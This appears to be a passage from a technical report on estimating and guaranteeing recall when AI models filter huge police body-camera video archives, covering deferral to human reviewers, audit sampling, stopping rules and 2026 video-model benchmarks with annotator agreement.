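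Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, added a limit on the share of cases that people can take. They proved that the best policy ranks cases by the machine's expected error minus the human's and sends those above a threshold to people, where the limit determines the threshold. In a simulation with 72 data points, a model trained to handle every case had an average loss of 0.0053. Sending the right cases to people reduced this to 0.0020, and training the model for its share of the work reduced it to 0.0009.

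Such specialisation is risky if the division of work later changes. When Okati and colleagues paired the specialised model with a deferral rule designed for the general one, the loss rose to 0.0031, because the specialised model performed poorly on cases that its training had left to people. If a police department trained a model this way and later cut its review hours, the model could end up deciding the clips it judges worst.

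People can also review a much smaller share of a large archive than of the data in these experiments. Okati and colleagues got their lowest error rates when people could judge up to 80 percent of the tweets in a hate speech test and up to 60 percent of the images in a galaxy test. One person working for a year could watch about 0.4 percent of a petabyte of video.

Rare events create a further problem for deferral rules that treat all errors alike. Suppose a clip has a 4 percent chance of being relevant. A machine that calls it irrelevant has a 96 percent chance of being right. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of relevant clips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would be right 94 percent of the time, so a rule that maximises accuracy leaves the clip with the machine. The cost rule sends it to the reviewer because 4 percent is far above the 0.1 percent threshold. A search for rare events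 therefore needs a rule that assigns different costs to different errors, which Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows.

Standard deferral also gives each case to either the machine or the person, even when both have useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where the machine has access to one feature of a case and the person has access to another. Each is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them can do better. A model that combines the machine's signal with the feature the person provides is right more often. In video search, a reviewer might know the layout of a building while the model has matched a voice across several recordings.

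### What the theory assumes

The cost rule requires *calibrated* scores, which means that among clips with a score of 0.001, one in a thousand is relevant. Raghu and colleagues note that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and they had to convert their network's outputs before using them as error probabilities. OmniEye's score measures how unusual a clip is, so a department couldn't compare it directly with a threshold of 0.001. Calibration at such low probabilities is also slow to check. A sample of 10,000 clips with a true relevance rate of 0.001 would take 83 hours to watch and would contain about 10 relevant clips, give or take three. Ranking is less demanding because the scores only have to put the clips in the correct order.

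The theory also assumes that future footage resembles the footage used to set the rule. A new camera model, a change of season or a different kind of incident can alter both the scores and the base rate. Learning to defer also requires past human decisions, which are scarce. Okati and colleagues chose their two datasets because few other large public datasets had several human judgments per item.

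The harm from missing a clip is also hard to judge. A moderation team can estimate what a minute of review costs, but people will disagree about how bad it would be to miss the only recording of a killing. The harm also changes during a search, because once a reviewer has found one clip of a five-minute struggle, missing the next matters much less. The simple rule ignores this because it treats every clip separately.

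Most of the early work also treats a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, and several papers from 2026 challenge this. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with each additional case. In one example, it starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 and declines towards 50. Sending a case to this reviewer can therefore make them less reliable on later ones. A deferral method that tracked workload beat older methods on four image datasets. However, the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same kind of curve that the researchers used to train the method.

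Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, based simulated reviewers on how the accuracy of three real image annotators changed over time. Accounting for these changes raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Their system gets feedback on reviewers' accuracy only from the cases it defers to them, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that a tired reviewer has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem where both the available reviewers and their accuracy change over time.

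The mix of cases that the machine sends to reviewers may also affect how accurately they judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods for choosing which cases to defer to people, using chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10 percent of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. People classified 72 percent of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine in ten were.

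This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, but their evidence for this is exploratory. The participants were not experts, and classifying galaxies is quite different from looking for a weapon in shaky footage. Still, the result casts doubt on the serial and parallel calculations above, which use the same 70 percent catch rate whether a person watches the whole archive or only flagged clips. In the worked example, relevant clips are 43 times as common among the flagged clips as in the archive, so a reviewer's catch rate could be quite different in the two cases.

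## How to estimate what the machine missed

An *audit sample* is a random selection of unflagged clips that a person watches to estimate how many relevant ones the model missed. The *elusion rate* is the share of unflagged clips that are relevant. Lawyers use the same term when searching large collections of email for documents they must give the other side in a lawsuit.

Suppose reviewers have found F relevant clips among the flagged ones, and U unflagged clips remain with an elusion rate of e. Then

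recall = F / (F + e × U)

The team knows F and U at the end of a review, so it only has to estimate e. In the million-clip example, F is 900, U is 979,120 and e is 100 / 979,120, or about 0.01 percent. Recall is therefore 90 percent.

A search with a low elusion rate can still have very poor recall. If the model had flagged the same number of clips but found only 100 of the 1,000 relevant ones, the elusion rate would still be just 0.09 percent, and the team could truthfully report that more than 99.9 percent of the unflagged clips were irrelevant. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make the same point about systematic reviews, in which researchers screen thousands of papers to find every study on a question. If 2 percent of the unread papers are relevant, the number missed depends on how many papers are unread.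 ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for specialists in legal document review, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor draws n unflagged clips at random and none of them is relevant. If the elusion rate is e, each clip has a 1 − e chance of being irrelevant, so the chance of such an empty sample is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the largest elusion rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent:

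(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. If the elusion rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of finding no relevant video in the sample would be less than 5 percent, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

In the million-clip example, watching a sample of 3,000 unflagged clips takes 25 hours. If the sample contains no misses, the team can put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the share of misses among all unflagged clips. That allows up to 979 misses among the 979,120 unflagged clips, so the team can claim only that recall is at least 900 / 1,879, or 48 percent.

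To show that recall is at least 80 percent, the team has to rule out more than 225 misses, because 900 / 1,125 is 80 percent. This requires viewing a sample of about 13,000 clips, which takes 109 hours, and finding no misses. Since the model missed 100 clips, a sample of that size contains 1.3 of them on average. The audit would therefore fail to confirm 80 percent recall about three-quarters of the time, even though true recall is 90 percent.

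A larger sample can contain a few relevant clips and still support the claim. The table shows how large it has to be.

| Most relevant clips the sample may contain | Clips to watch | Hours | Chance of passing if the model missed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 109 | 26% |
| 2 | 27,400 | 228 | 47% |
| 5 | 45,700 | 381 | 67% |
| 12 | 84,600 | 705 | 90% |

An audit with a good chance of passing takes about four times the 174 hours it took to watch all the flagged clips. At $0.25 a clip, the audit costs about $21,000. In the earlier cost example, all 100 misses together did $25,000 of harm, so the audit makes sense only if each miss does much more harm than in that example, or if the organisation has to prove its recall to a court or regulator.

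The auditor has to choose a row of the table before sampling starts. If the auditor plans for a sample with no relevant clips, finds one, and then keeps drawing clips until the estimate looks better, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

Low base rates cause the same trouble in legal work. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that when few documents are relevant, estimating recall directly requires a very large random sample, which is one reason lawyers have turned to elusion tests. An elusion test is easier to carry out, but as the table shows, using one to prove a particular level of recall takes just as much work.

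### Sampling more heavily where scores are higher

An auditor can often learn more from the same number of hours by using the model's scores. Clips just below the threshold are usually more likely to be relevant than clips near zero, so the auditor can sample them more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If clip i had a chance πᵢ of entering the sample, then

estimated misses = Σ 1 / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the relevant clips in the sample. A clip with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five, because on average four others like it went unwatched.

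Suppose that 90 of the 100 missed clips are among the 20,000 unflagged clips with the highest scores, and the other 10 are scattered among the remaining 959,120. An auditor who can watch 13,000 clips samples 4,000 from the high-scoring group and 9,000 from the rest. Each relevant clip found in the high-scoring group counts as 5 missed clips, and each one found in the rest counts as about 107.

On average, the high-scoring sample contains 18 relevant clips, which gives an estimate of 18 × 5 = 90 misses. In about one audit in eleven, the low-scoring sample also contains a relevant clip, which raises the estimate by 107. The estimate averages 100 misses over many audits. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a single audit typically strays from that average, is 38 misses, compared with 86 for a uniform sample of 13,000 clips. The weighted audit also finds about 18 relevant clips, compared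 with one or two in the uniform sample.

The improvement depends on the missed clips having scores just below the model's cutoff. If all 100 missed clips had low scores, the standard deviation would be 103, worse than for uniform sampling. Even when weighting improves the estimate of recall, it does little to help the auditor prove that recall reached 80 percent. If the 9,000 low-scoring clips contain nothing relevant, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 320 misses in that group, and 80 percent recall allows only 225 in total.

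### Choosing a threshold with SUPG

An audit measures how well a threshold performs after someone has chosen it. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, used weighted sampling to choose the threshold. They were working with biologists who had about nine months of video of flowering bushes, or 1.4 billion frames, and wanted to find the frames with hummingbirds, which made up less than 0.1 percent of the total. The biologists wanted recall of at least 90 percent and, if possible, precision above 20 percent. The precision of their motion detectors had been about 2 percent.

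The method, SUPG, takes a target recall γ and an acceptable failure probability δ, and aims to satisfy

Pr(recall ≥ γ) ≥ 1 − δ

A fast model first scores every frame from 0 to 1. SUPG then draws a sample of frames for a person or a slower, more accurate model to label. It makes nine-tenths of the sampling weight proportional to the square root of the score and spreads the other tenth evenly over all frames in case the scores are misleading. Under the square-root weighting, a frame scored 0.81 gets nine times the weight of a frame scored 0.01. Weighting by the score itself would give it 81 times the weight, which relies too much on the fast model being right.

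SUPG uses these labels to estimate the recall at each possible threshold, weighting each relevant frame by one divided by its chance of selection. It raises the recall target slightly to allow for sampling error, then picks the highest threshold that meets the raised target. It returns every frame above that threshold, plus any relevant frames from the sample.

Earlier systems such as NoScope labelled a uniform sample and assumed that its recall held for the whole collection. Kang and colleagues tested that approach 100 times on several datasets with a recall target of 90 percent, and it missed the target up to half the time. In a collection of 50,000 photographs with 50 hummingbirds, recall fell as low as 20 percent. A thousand random photographs from that collection contain one hummingbird on average, far too few to choose a threshold. SUPG missed the target in no more than the 5 percent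 of runs it allowed. Labelling 1,000 photographs cost about $80, compared with $4,000 for the whole collection. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) reports a gain in precision of up to 20-fold at a fixed recall target.

SUPG's guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests, because the statistics behind it hold exactly only as the sample size approaches infinity. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tested what happens when a model gives relevant items unexpected scores. They relabelled 100 of the hummingbird photographs with neighbouring scores as relevant, choosing the 100 lowest-scoring ones in one version. SUPG missed its recall target in more than 75 percent of runs, when it was supposed to miss in at most 10 percent. The same could happen in a video archive if a model consistently failed to recognise one kind of event.

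Zeighami and colleagues built an alternative called BARGAIN, whose guarantees hold for small samples. They also proved that any method that samples high-scoring items more heavily and meets its recall target on every possible dataset must return a list with low precision when few items are relevant. In their tests on the hummingbird photographs, a strict version of BARGAIN with 400 labels and a 90 percent recall target had a precision of 0.1 percent. This equals the base rate, so returning the whole collection would have been just as precise.

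A relaxed version reached 97.8 percent precision, compared with 90.3 percent for SUPG, and still met the target on the original photographs. It did so by concentrating on score ranges where at least 2 percent of items are relevant, and its guarantee does not cover relevant items outside those ranges. In the million-clip example, only 0.01 percent of unflagged clips are relevant, so the guarantee would probably not cover most of the misses. The relaxation is reasonable if relevant clips nearly always get high scores, but the team can test this only by watching low-scoring clips.

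### Prediction-powered inference

People sometimes search an archive to estimate how often something appears, rather than to find particular clips. For example, a marine biologist may want to know what share of an archive shows a certain fish. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the model's answers for the whole archive with a person's answers for a small random sample. Its confidence intervals are valid however accurate the model is, but a more accurate model makes them narrower.

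*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a general form. With g for the model's prediction and z for the person's answer,

estimate = λ × (average g over unwatched clips) + average of (z − λ × g) over watched clips

The first part uses the model's predictions and the second corrects them. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

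Suppose λ is 1 and the model reports the fish in 32 percent of the archive. A person watches 1,000 random clips and finds the fish in 310, while the model reported it in 330 of them. The model overcounts by 2 percentage points in this sample, so the estimate for the archive is 30 percent. If the person and the model disagreed on 50 of the 1,000 clips, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. With the person's answers alone, the margin would be 2.9 points, and halving it would take four times as many clips.

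The method helps much less with rare events. In the million-clip example, the model's wrong flags outnumber the relevant clips by 20 to 1. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance of the estimate about 20 times as large as it would be without the model. The best value of λ, about 0.04, reduces the variance by only 4 percent. The model would help more if it produced scores that separated relevant from irrelevant clips more sharply than these yes-or-no flags do. Prediction-powered inference is therefore a good choice for counting common animals, but a police department would still need large samples to count missed uses of force.

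### When to stop working down a ranked list

Reviewers who work down a ranked list decide how much video to leave unwatched. Researchers and lawyers have studied this decision for years because they use models to rank documents in the same way.

A simple rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant items in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this on 21 collections of papers from finished reviews, where they already knew which papers were relevant. They ran the rule 100 times on each collection, aiming to find 95 percent of the relevant papers. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41 percent of the reading on average but missed the target 39 percent of the time.

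Reviewers can also estimate the number of relevant items from a random sample at the start, and stop when they have found that many. *When to stop reviewing* (2026) gives an example in which 5 of 100 sampled papers are relevant, which suggests 500 in a collection of 10,000, but cautions that the estimate is imprecise. By standard methods, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,130. If the estimate is too high, reviewers keep looking for papers that don't exist, and if it's too low, they stop early. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, this approach missed the target 40 percent of the time, and the most common saving in work was zero.

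Their own method starts with the ranked list and later switches to a random sample of the unread papers. It assumes that recall is still below the target and calculates K, the smallest number of relevant papers that would then remain. It then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pile without putting anything back, to calculate how likely the sample would be to contain as few relevant papers as it did if K remained. Reviewers stop when that probability falls below 5 percent. In the million-clip example with an 80 percent target, K is 226 and an empty sample of about 12,900 clips is enough, which is close to the number the rule of three gives.

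This method missed the 95 percent target in 3.3 percent of runs and saved 15 percent of the reading. A variant that treats the most recently read papers as a random sample missed the target in 1 percent of runs and saved 17 percent of the reading. The variant works as long as the papers the model picks are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones.

The savings were smallest when few papers were relevant. In one collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant papers and had 5,029 papers left to read. To establish 95 percent recall, they had to rule out three or more relevant papers among those 5,029, which would have meant reading a sample of about 3,200 even if none of them were relevant. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, and a sample of about 700 with no relevant papers would have been enough.

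If a petabyte takes one person 247 years to watch, saving 17 percent still leaves 205 years. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used a basic model on collections of fewer than 9,000 papers each, so their percentages don't carry over directly to video. Still, someone who has to demonstrate 95 percent recall in a search for rare events should expect to watch far more footage than just the relevant clips.

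### Evidence from legal document review

Lawyers call the use of models to select documents *technology-assisted review*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recommends sampling when a court or another party needs a statistical guarantee, but notes that sampling is too expensive in many settings. Some systems estimate recall during the search, using the same human judgments that train the model and complete part of the review.

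*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) analyses a rule for when to stop reviewing. Reviewers first sample the whole collection at random until they have a set number of relevant documents. They then work down the ranked list until they have found all of those documents again. With 14 such documents, they can be 95 percent confident that recall is at least 80 percent. If recall were lower, the chance of having already found all 14 in the list would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. With 13, it could be as high as 5.5 percent.

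In an archive where one clip in a thousand is relevant, finding 14 relevant clips at random would mean watching about 14,000 clips, or 117 hours of video. The rule also tends to overshoot the recall target. Reviewers who wait until they find the last of the 14 stop at 93 percent recall on average, and the final part of the list can be long. With a larger test set, reviewers can stop before finding every clip in it, which brings average recall closer to the target. The extra sampling is worthwhile if it saves more review time than it takes.

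In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest examined a 2016 evaluation in which a simulated reviewer judged each document that a team selected. Each method's score was its recall when the number of documents reviewed equalled the number of relevant documents in the collection. The fully automatic baseline scored 0.71, higher than two methods with human help, which scored 0.67 and 0.51. Grossman and colleagues also investigated whether chance and inconsistent procedures could have affected the comparison. Two human-assisted entries are too few to settle whether human help improves selection for documents, let alone for video.

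Systematic reviewers often don't report how they decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews that let a model exclude papers nobody had read. The researchers didn't state their stopping rule in 57 of them, and discussed the possible bias or limitations in only seven. Without the rule and the number of unread papers, readers can't tell how much a review might have missed. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* notes that researchers haven't agreed on a suitable rule, and that most ready-to-use tools don't include one.

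### When auditors make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every relevant clip they watch. If they catch only a share r and find nothing relevant in a sample of n clips, the upper bound is 3 / (r × n). At r = 0.7, the audit of 13,000 clips has to grow to about 18,600 to keep the same bound, which takes 155 hours. An organisation can estimate r by mixing in test clips whose correct answers it already knows.

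Auditors' false alarms distort the result in the other direction. An auditor who wrongly marks one irrelevant clip in a thousand as relevant would produce 13 false finds in 13,000 clips, compared with 1.3 real ones. A second person therefore needs to check each find before anyone uses it to calculate recall.

An audit of only the unflagged clips also overlooks relevant clips that the model flagged but reviewers rejected. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the relevant clips the model flags, they reject 270 in the example, nearly three times as many as the model missed. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent case over a neck-worn fan in which the plaintiff had to redo part of its document search and run an elusion test. The test had to sample documents that reviewers had rejected as well as those that no search term had matched.

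A video team can do the same with little effort. About one in 75 of the clips its reviewers rejected is relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 rejected clips would contain about 13 relevant ones and take just over eight hours to watch. If the auditor also catches 70 percent, they would find about nine.

The auditor's judgments also have to be independent of the search. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate means little without this independence. An auditor who knows that the model and a colleague have both rejected a clip may be inclined to reject it too. Mixing flagged, rejected and unflagged clips in one queue, with no sign of where each came from, reduces that risk.

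### Neighbouring clips and changing archives

Watching 3,000 scattered clips is awkward, so an auditor may prefer to watch 25 complete one-hour recordings. Both take 25 hours, but the complete recordings usually give less information. Clips from one recording share a camera, an officer, a place and often the same light, and if the model misses one relevant clip it may well miss the next. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

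design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of clips taken from each recording, and ρ measures how much more alike two clips from the same recording are than two random clips. With m = 120 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 7, so the 3,000 clips give about as much information as 430 independent ones. This raises the rule of three's upper bound on misses from 979 to roughly 6,800. Drawing each clip separately from the whole archive avoids this problem, even when the missed clips occur in runs.

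The number of missed clips can also differ greatly from the number of missed incidents. The 100 missed clips in the example could come from 100 incidents, or from 10 incidents with 10 clips each. A team that cares about incidents should decide in advance how to group clips, and count an incident as found if reviewers saw any part of it.

An audit describes the archive at the time the sample was drawn. Kang and colleagues set a threshold for 95 percent recall using labels for an entire older dataset, then applied it to changed images. Recall was 54 percent on photographs with added fog and 89 percent on street video from a different day. SUPG, which used a limited number of new labels from the changed images, averaged 100 percent on the foggy photographs and 96 percent on the street video. For the street video, a computationally intensive detection model supplied the labels treated as correct,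 so those figures measure agreement with that model rather than with a person.

New footage arrives continuously in many archives. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) adapts SUPG to data that arrives in batches. The method draws new labels from each batch, adjusts its thresholds and aims for stated levels of both precision and recall. At its best settings, it averaged 0.989 across six datasets, on a scale where 1 means perfect precision and recall. The labels treated as correct came from a large language model. The method doesn't go back to earlier batches, so if a better threshold emerges in March, someone would have to rerun January's footage separately.

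Repeated audits need a stricter error limit for each test than a single audit does. Suppose a department tests its system's recall every month, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a system that falls just short of the target. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in a year is 46 percent. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally correct for repeated testing, although their simulations suggested that this made little practical difference. BARGAIN uses a statistical test that stays valid when the sampler checks the result after every new label.

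### The one clip that matters

Overall recall can be high even when the model misses every example of an important kind of event. If 50 of 1,000 relevant clips show a weapon in the dark, and the model misses all 50 but finds the rest, overall recall is 95 percent. The team can reduce this risk by setting a separate recall target for each important category and sampling more heavily from dark footage or particular cameras. It has to choose these groups before seeing the results, and each group needs a large enough sample of its own.

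No sample of practical size can be relied on to find a single decisive clip. If one recording of a killing is among the 979,120 unflagged clips, an audit of 13,000 has a 1.3 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, someone would have to watch 95 percent of the unflagged footage, or about 7,750 hours. High average recall does little for a family if the missed clips include the only evidence of how their relative died.

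Investigators looking for such a clip can do better by using a complaint, an ambulance log or another camera to narrow the search to one place and time. If ten cameras recorded the relevant hour, watching all the footage takes ten hours, less than a tenth of the time needed for the audit of 13,000 clips.

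## How models score against human labels

An audit sample measures how well a search worked after it has run. Someone choosing a system beforehand needs a *benchmark*, a set of recordings that people have already labelled, on which anyone can run a model and count its errors. Three research teams published tests of this kind on police body-camera footage in 2026. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of research on video models, describes such footage as a setting where consequential events are rare and visibility is poor. One team asked models to name an action, another asked for a timed list of events, and the Rochester team asked for an order in which to watch clips, so their scores are not directly comparable.

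### Recognising an action in a clip

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise actions that matter to people who study policing. The team gathered 185 hours of publicly available recordings from police in three US states and Washington, D.C. Thirty-three students labelled one-second, ten-second and one-minute clips for running, handcuffing, drawn weapons and medical attention. The team ran 12 models on the benchmark. Princeton Engineering reports that the most accurate models correctly identified what was happening in about 77 percent of the one-minute clips, and the least accurate in 11 percent.

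The benchmark has two tasks, assigning action labels and answering multiple-choice questions, and Princeton Engineering doesn't attribute the 77 percent to either. This matters because guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. An accuracy figure also combines misses with wrong flags, which have very different consequences in a search.

Suppose a model correctly labeled 77 percent of relevant clips and 77 percent of irrelevant ones. In the earlier archive of a million clips, 1,000 of them relevant, it would flag 770 relevant clips and about 230,000 irrelevant ones. Reviewers would have to watch 1,921 hours of video instead of 8,333, and about one in 300 flagged clips would be relevant. If the model were 95 percent accurate on both, they would have to watch 424 hours, and the flagged clips would include 950 relevant ones.

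Jihoon Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95 percent accuracy would not be good enough for real use. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez added that if a system fails in one case out of 20, people will always question whether it helps. That standard is sensible for software whose output goes straight into a record, but it's probably too strict for software that only decides what a person watches next. A twentyfold cut in viewing would be valuable to a department that now watches almost nothing, though much less so if the missed 5 percent are mostly the serious cases. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues found that even the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to predict high-risk actions such as "Weapon Out", so a model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it finds drawn weapons.

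Olga Russakovsky attributes the errors to training on staged, well-lit, clear video. If she is right, a high score on ordinary video benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can handle body-camera footage. The models that Princeton Engineering names, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5VL, date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what late-2026 models can do. The team also didn't test the specialised products sold to police departments.

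### Finding and timing events

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, gave newer models the harder job of listing each event in a recording with its type, start and end. Their test set, UKBWV-27, has 27 recordings from 16 UK police forces, totalling 118 minutes. News outlets had published 24 and police forces the other three. The researchers cut out studio scenes, helicopter shots and captioned stretches so the models received only body-camera footage.

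One model first divided every recording into chapters. Each system then listed the events it found in each of these same chapters. GPT-5 sorted the events into 16 types, such as Taser use or roadside stop and search, without seeing the video. It could change an event's type, but it could not change its times or add or remove events.

Mustafa and Husain counted a reported event as correct if it had the same type as an event on the human-checked list and the two overlapped enough in time. They measured overlap by *intersection over union*, the time that both intervals cover divided by the time that at least one covers, and required at least 0.3. Suppose an officer handcuffs someone from 60 to 80 seconds into a recording. A report of handcuffing from 70 to 90 seconds overlaps the real event for 10 of the 30 seconds that the two cover together, so it scores 0.33 and counts as correct. A report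 from 70 to 95 seconds overlaps for 10 of 35 seconds and scores 0.29, so it counts as a false report and the real event counts as a miss.

*Event F1* combines precision P, here the share of reported events that are correct, with recall R, the share of listed events that the system found:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a system can't get a high score by reporting everything or almost nothing. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its last column includes speech that a system failed to transcribe.

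| System | Event F1 | Reported events that the footage doesn't support | Speech with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of a picture model and a speech model | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

An F1 of 63.1 could mean that precision and recall are both 63 percent, that precision is 50 percent and recall is 85, or the reverse. The difference matters to someone searching an archive, because a system with 85 percent recall misses 15 events in 100, while one with 50 percent recall misses half. Mustafa and Husain's main results give only the combined score.

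The hybrid is the researchers' own system. It scored 2.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27 recordings, a lead too small to show which would do better on other footage. Each system ran only once, and the researchers had used the same recordings when designing their prompts. The gap between the hybrid and Nemotron is larger. It matters to police forces that can't send footage to an outside company, because Nemotron was the only general-purpose model tested that they could run on their own computers.

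An event is unsupported when the recording doesn't bear it out. The share of unsupported events measures something different from F1, since a system can describe a real event and still fail to match the list, for example if its times are wrong. Another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, judged whether each reported event was supported. To check the judge, two people labelled 100 events without seeing its answers. The judge accepted one of the 25 events they considered unsupported and rejected three of the 75 they considered supported. If those error rates held throughout the test, the hybrid's true share of unsupported events would be nearer 10 percent than 13.6. But the check included only 25 unsupported events, so the judge could plausibly be accepting as many as one in five unsupported events.

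A reviewer who opens the footage can usually dismiss an unsupported event quickly. But if the event appears in a written summary that nobody checks against the recording, the error could end up in a case file.

All the systems did worse on longer and noisier recordings. The hybrid's F1 was 68.3 on recordings under two minutes and 53.0 on those over five minutes. On three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, it was 49.7, and the other systems scored between 37.8 and 44.9. The effect of length is hard to explain, because every system processed the video 120 seconds at a time. The longer recordings may have shown more complicated incidents. Only seven recordings ran over five minutes, and the longest was just under 16 minutes, about a thirtieth of an eight-hour shift.

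Two other AI models drafted the list of correct answers, and two annotators then corrected the draft against the footage. An annotator working from a draft can easily overlook an event that both models left out. A system would then lose nothing for missing that event and would be marked wrong for reporting it. The scores may therefore overstate recall for the kinds of event that AI models tend to miss.

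### When annotators disagree

In Rochester, Keita and colleagues drew 1,000 recordings from more than 90,000, sampling each year in proportion to its share of the total. They ran OmniEye on the sample and randomly picked 500 of the resulting clips for two annotators, who worked without seeing any model's output. Random selection roughly preserved the mix of dull and eventful footage that the department holds.

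Annotator A is the one who marked 278 clips as worth reviewing, and annotator B the one who marked 59. They gave the same yes-or-no answer on 55 percent of the clips. Two people marking clips at random would also agree sometimes, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Annotator A marked 55.6 percent of the clips and annotator B marked 11.8 percent. At those rates, chance alone would lead them both to mark a clip 6.6 percent of the time and both to leave it unmarked 39.2 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 45.7 percent after rounding, and

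κ = (0.550 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.171

The low kappa comes almost entirely from the different numbers of clips the annotators marked. Even if all 59 of annotator B's clips had been among annotator A's 278, kappa would have been only 0.193. The actual overlap was 56 clips, compared with about 33 expected by chance, which supports the earlier impression that the two ranked the footage similarly. They differed even more over the most serious category, high priority, which annotator A gave to 90 clips and annotator B gave to one.

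A model's score against one person's labels is only meaningful alongside a human score. If annotator B's labels were the correct answers, annotator A would have a recall of 95 percent, a precision of 20 percent and an F1 of 33. That doesn't make her a bad annotator, and a model that copied her judgments perfectly would get the same score. Mustafa and Husain didn't measure how much their two annotators agreed before settling their differences, so they have no human score to compare with 63.1.

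OmniEye agreed with annotator A (kappa 0.290) more than annotator B did. But kappa tends to be higher when two raters have similar totals, and OmniEye placed 168 clips above "Boring", compared with 278 for annotator A and 59 for annotator B. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that OmniEye judges footage better than a person.

The annotators disagreed most about footage showing the things that police reviewers look for. They disagreed in 10 percent of cases where one of them had noted that nothing notable happened, compared with 60 percent for restraint or handcuffing and 63 percent for officers interacting with a subject. An informal session with departmental reviewers suggests one reason. Reviewers thinking about tactics saw nothing in common between two recordings, while those thinking about procedure saw that both were traffic stops in which the driver at first refused to get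 out of the car. Keita and colleagues consider both readings correct and conclude that whether a clip is worth reviewing depends partly on the reviewer's purpose.

Annotator A marked 34 clips as impossible to assess and annotator B marked 23, because the camera was covered, pointed the wrong way or recorded in very poor light. The main analysis counts these clips as not worth reviewing. Counting them as worth reviewing raises kappa only to 0.191, but the choice matters more in a real search, where someone investigating a complaint might want to see a clip precisely because the camera was covered.

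### Why a useful ranking can be an unsafe filter

Since the annotators broadly agreed on the order, Keita and colleagues also tested how well OmniEye ranks clips. They sorted the 500 clips by the model's unusualness score. The table shows the share of clips near the top of the list that each annotator marked.

| Clips | High priority (annotator A) | Worth reviewing (annotator A) | Worth reviewing (annotator B) |
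|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 18.0% | 55.6% | 11.8% |
| Top 100 | 43% | 84% | 29% |
| Top 50 | 48% | 82% | 38% |
| Top 25 | 60% | 88% | 48% |

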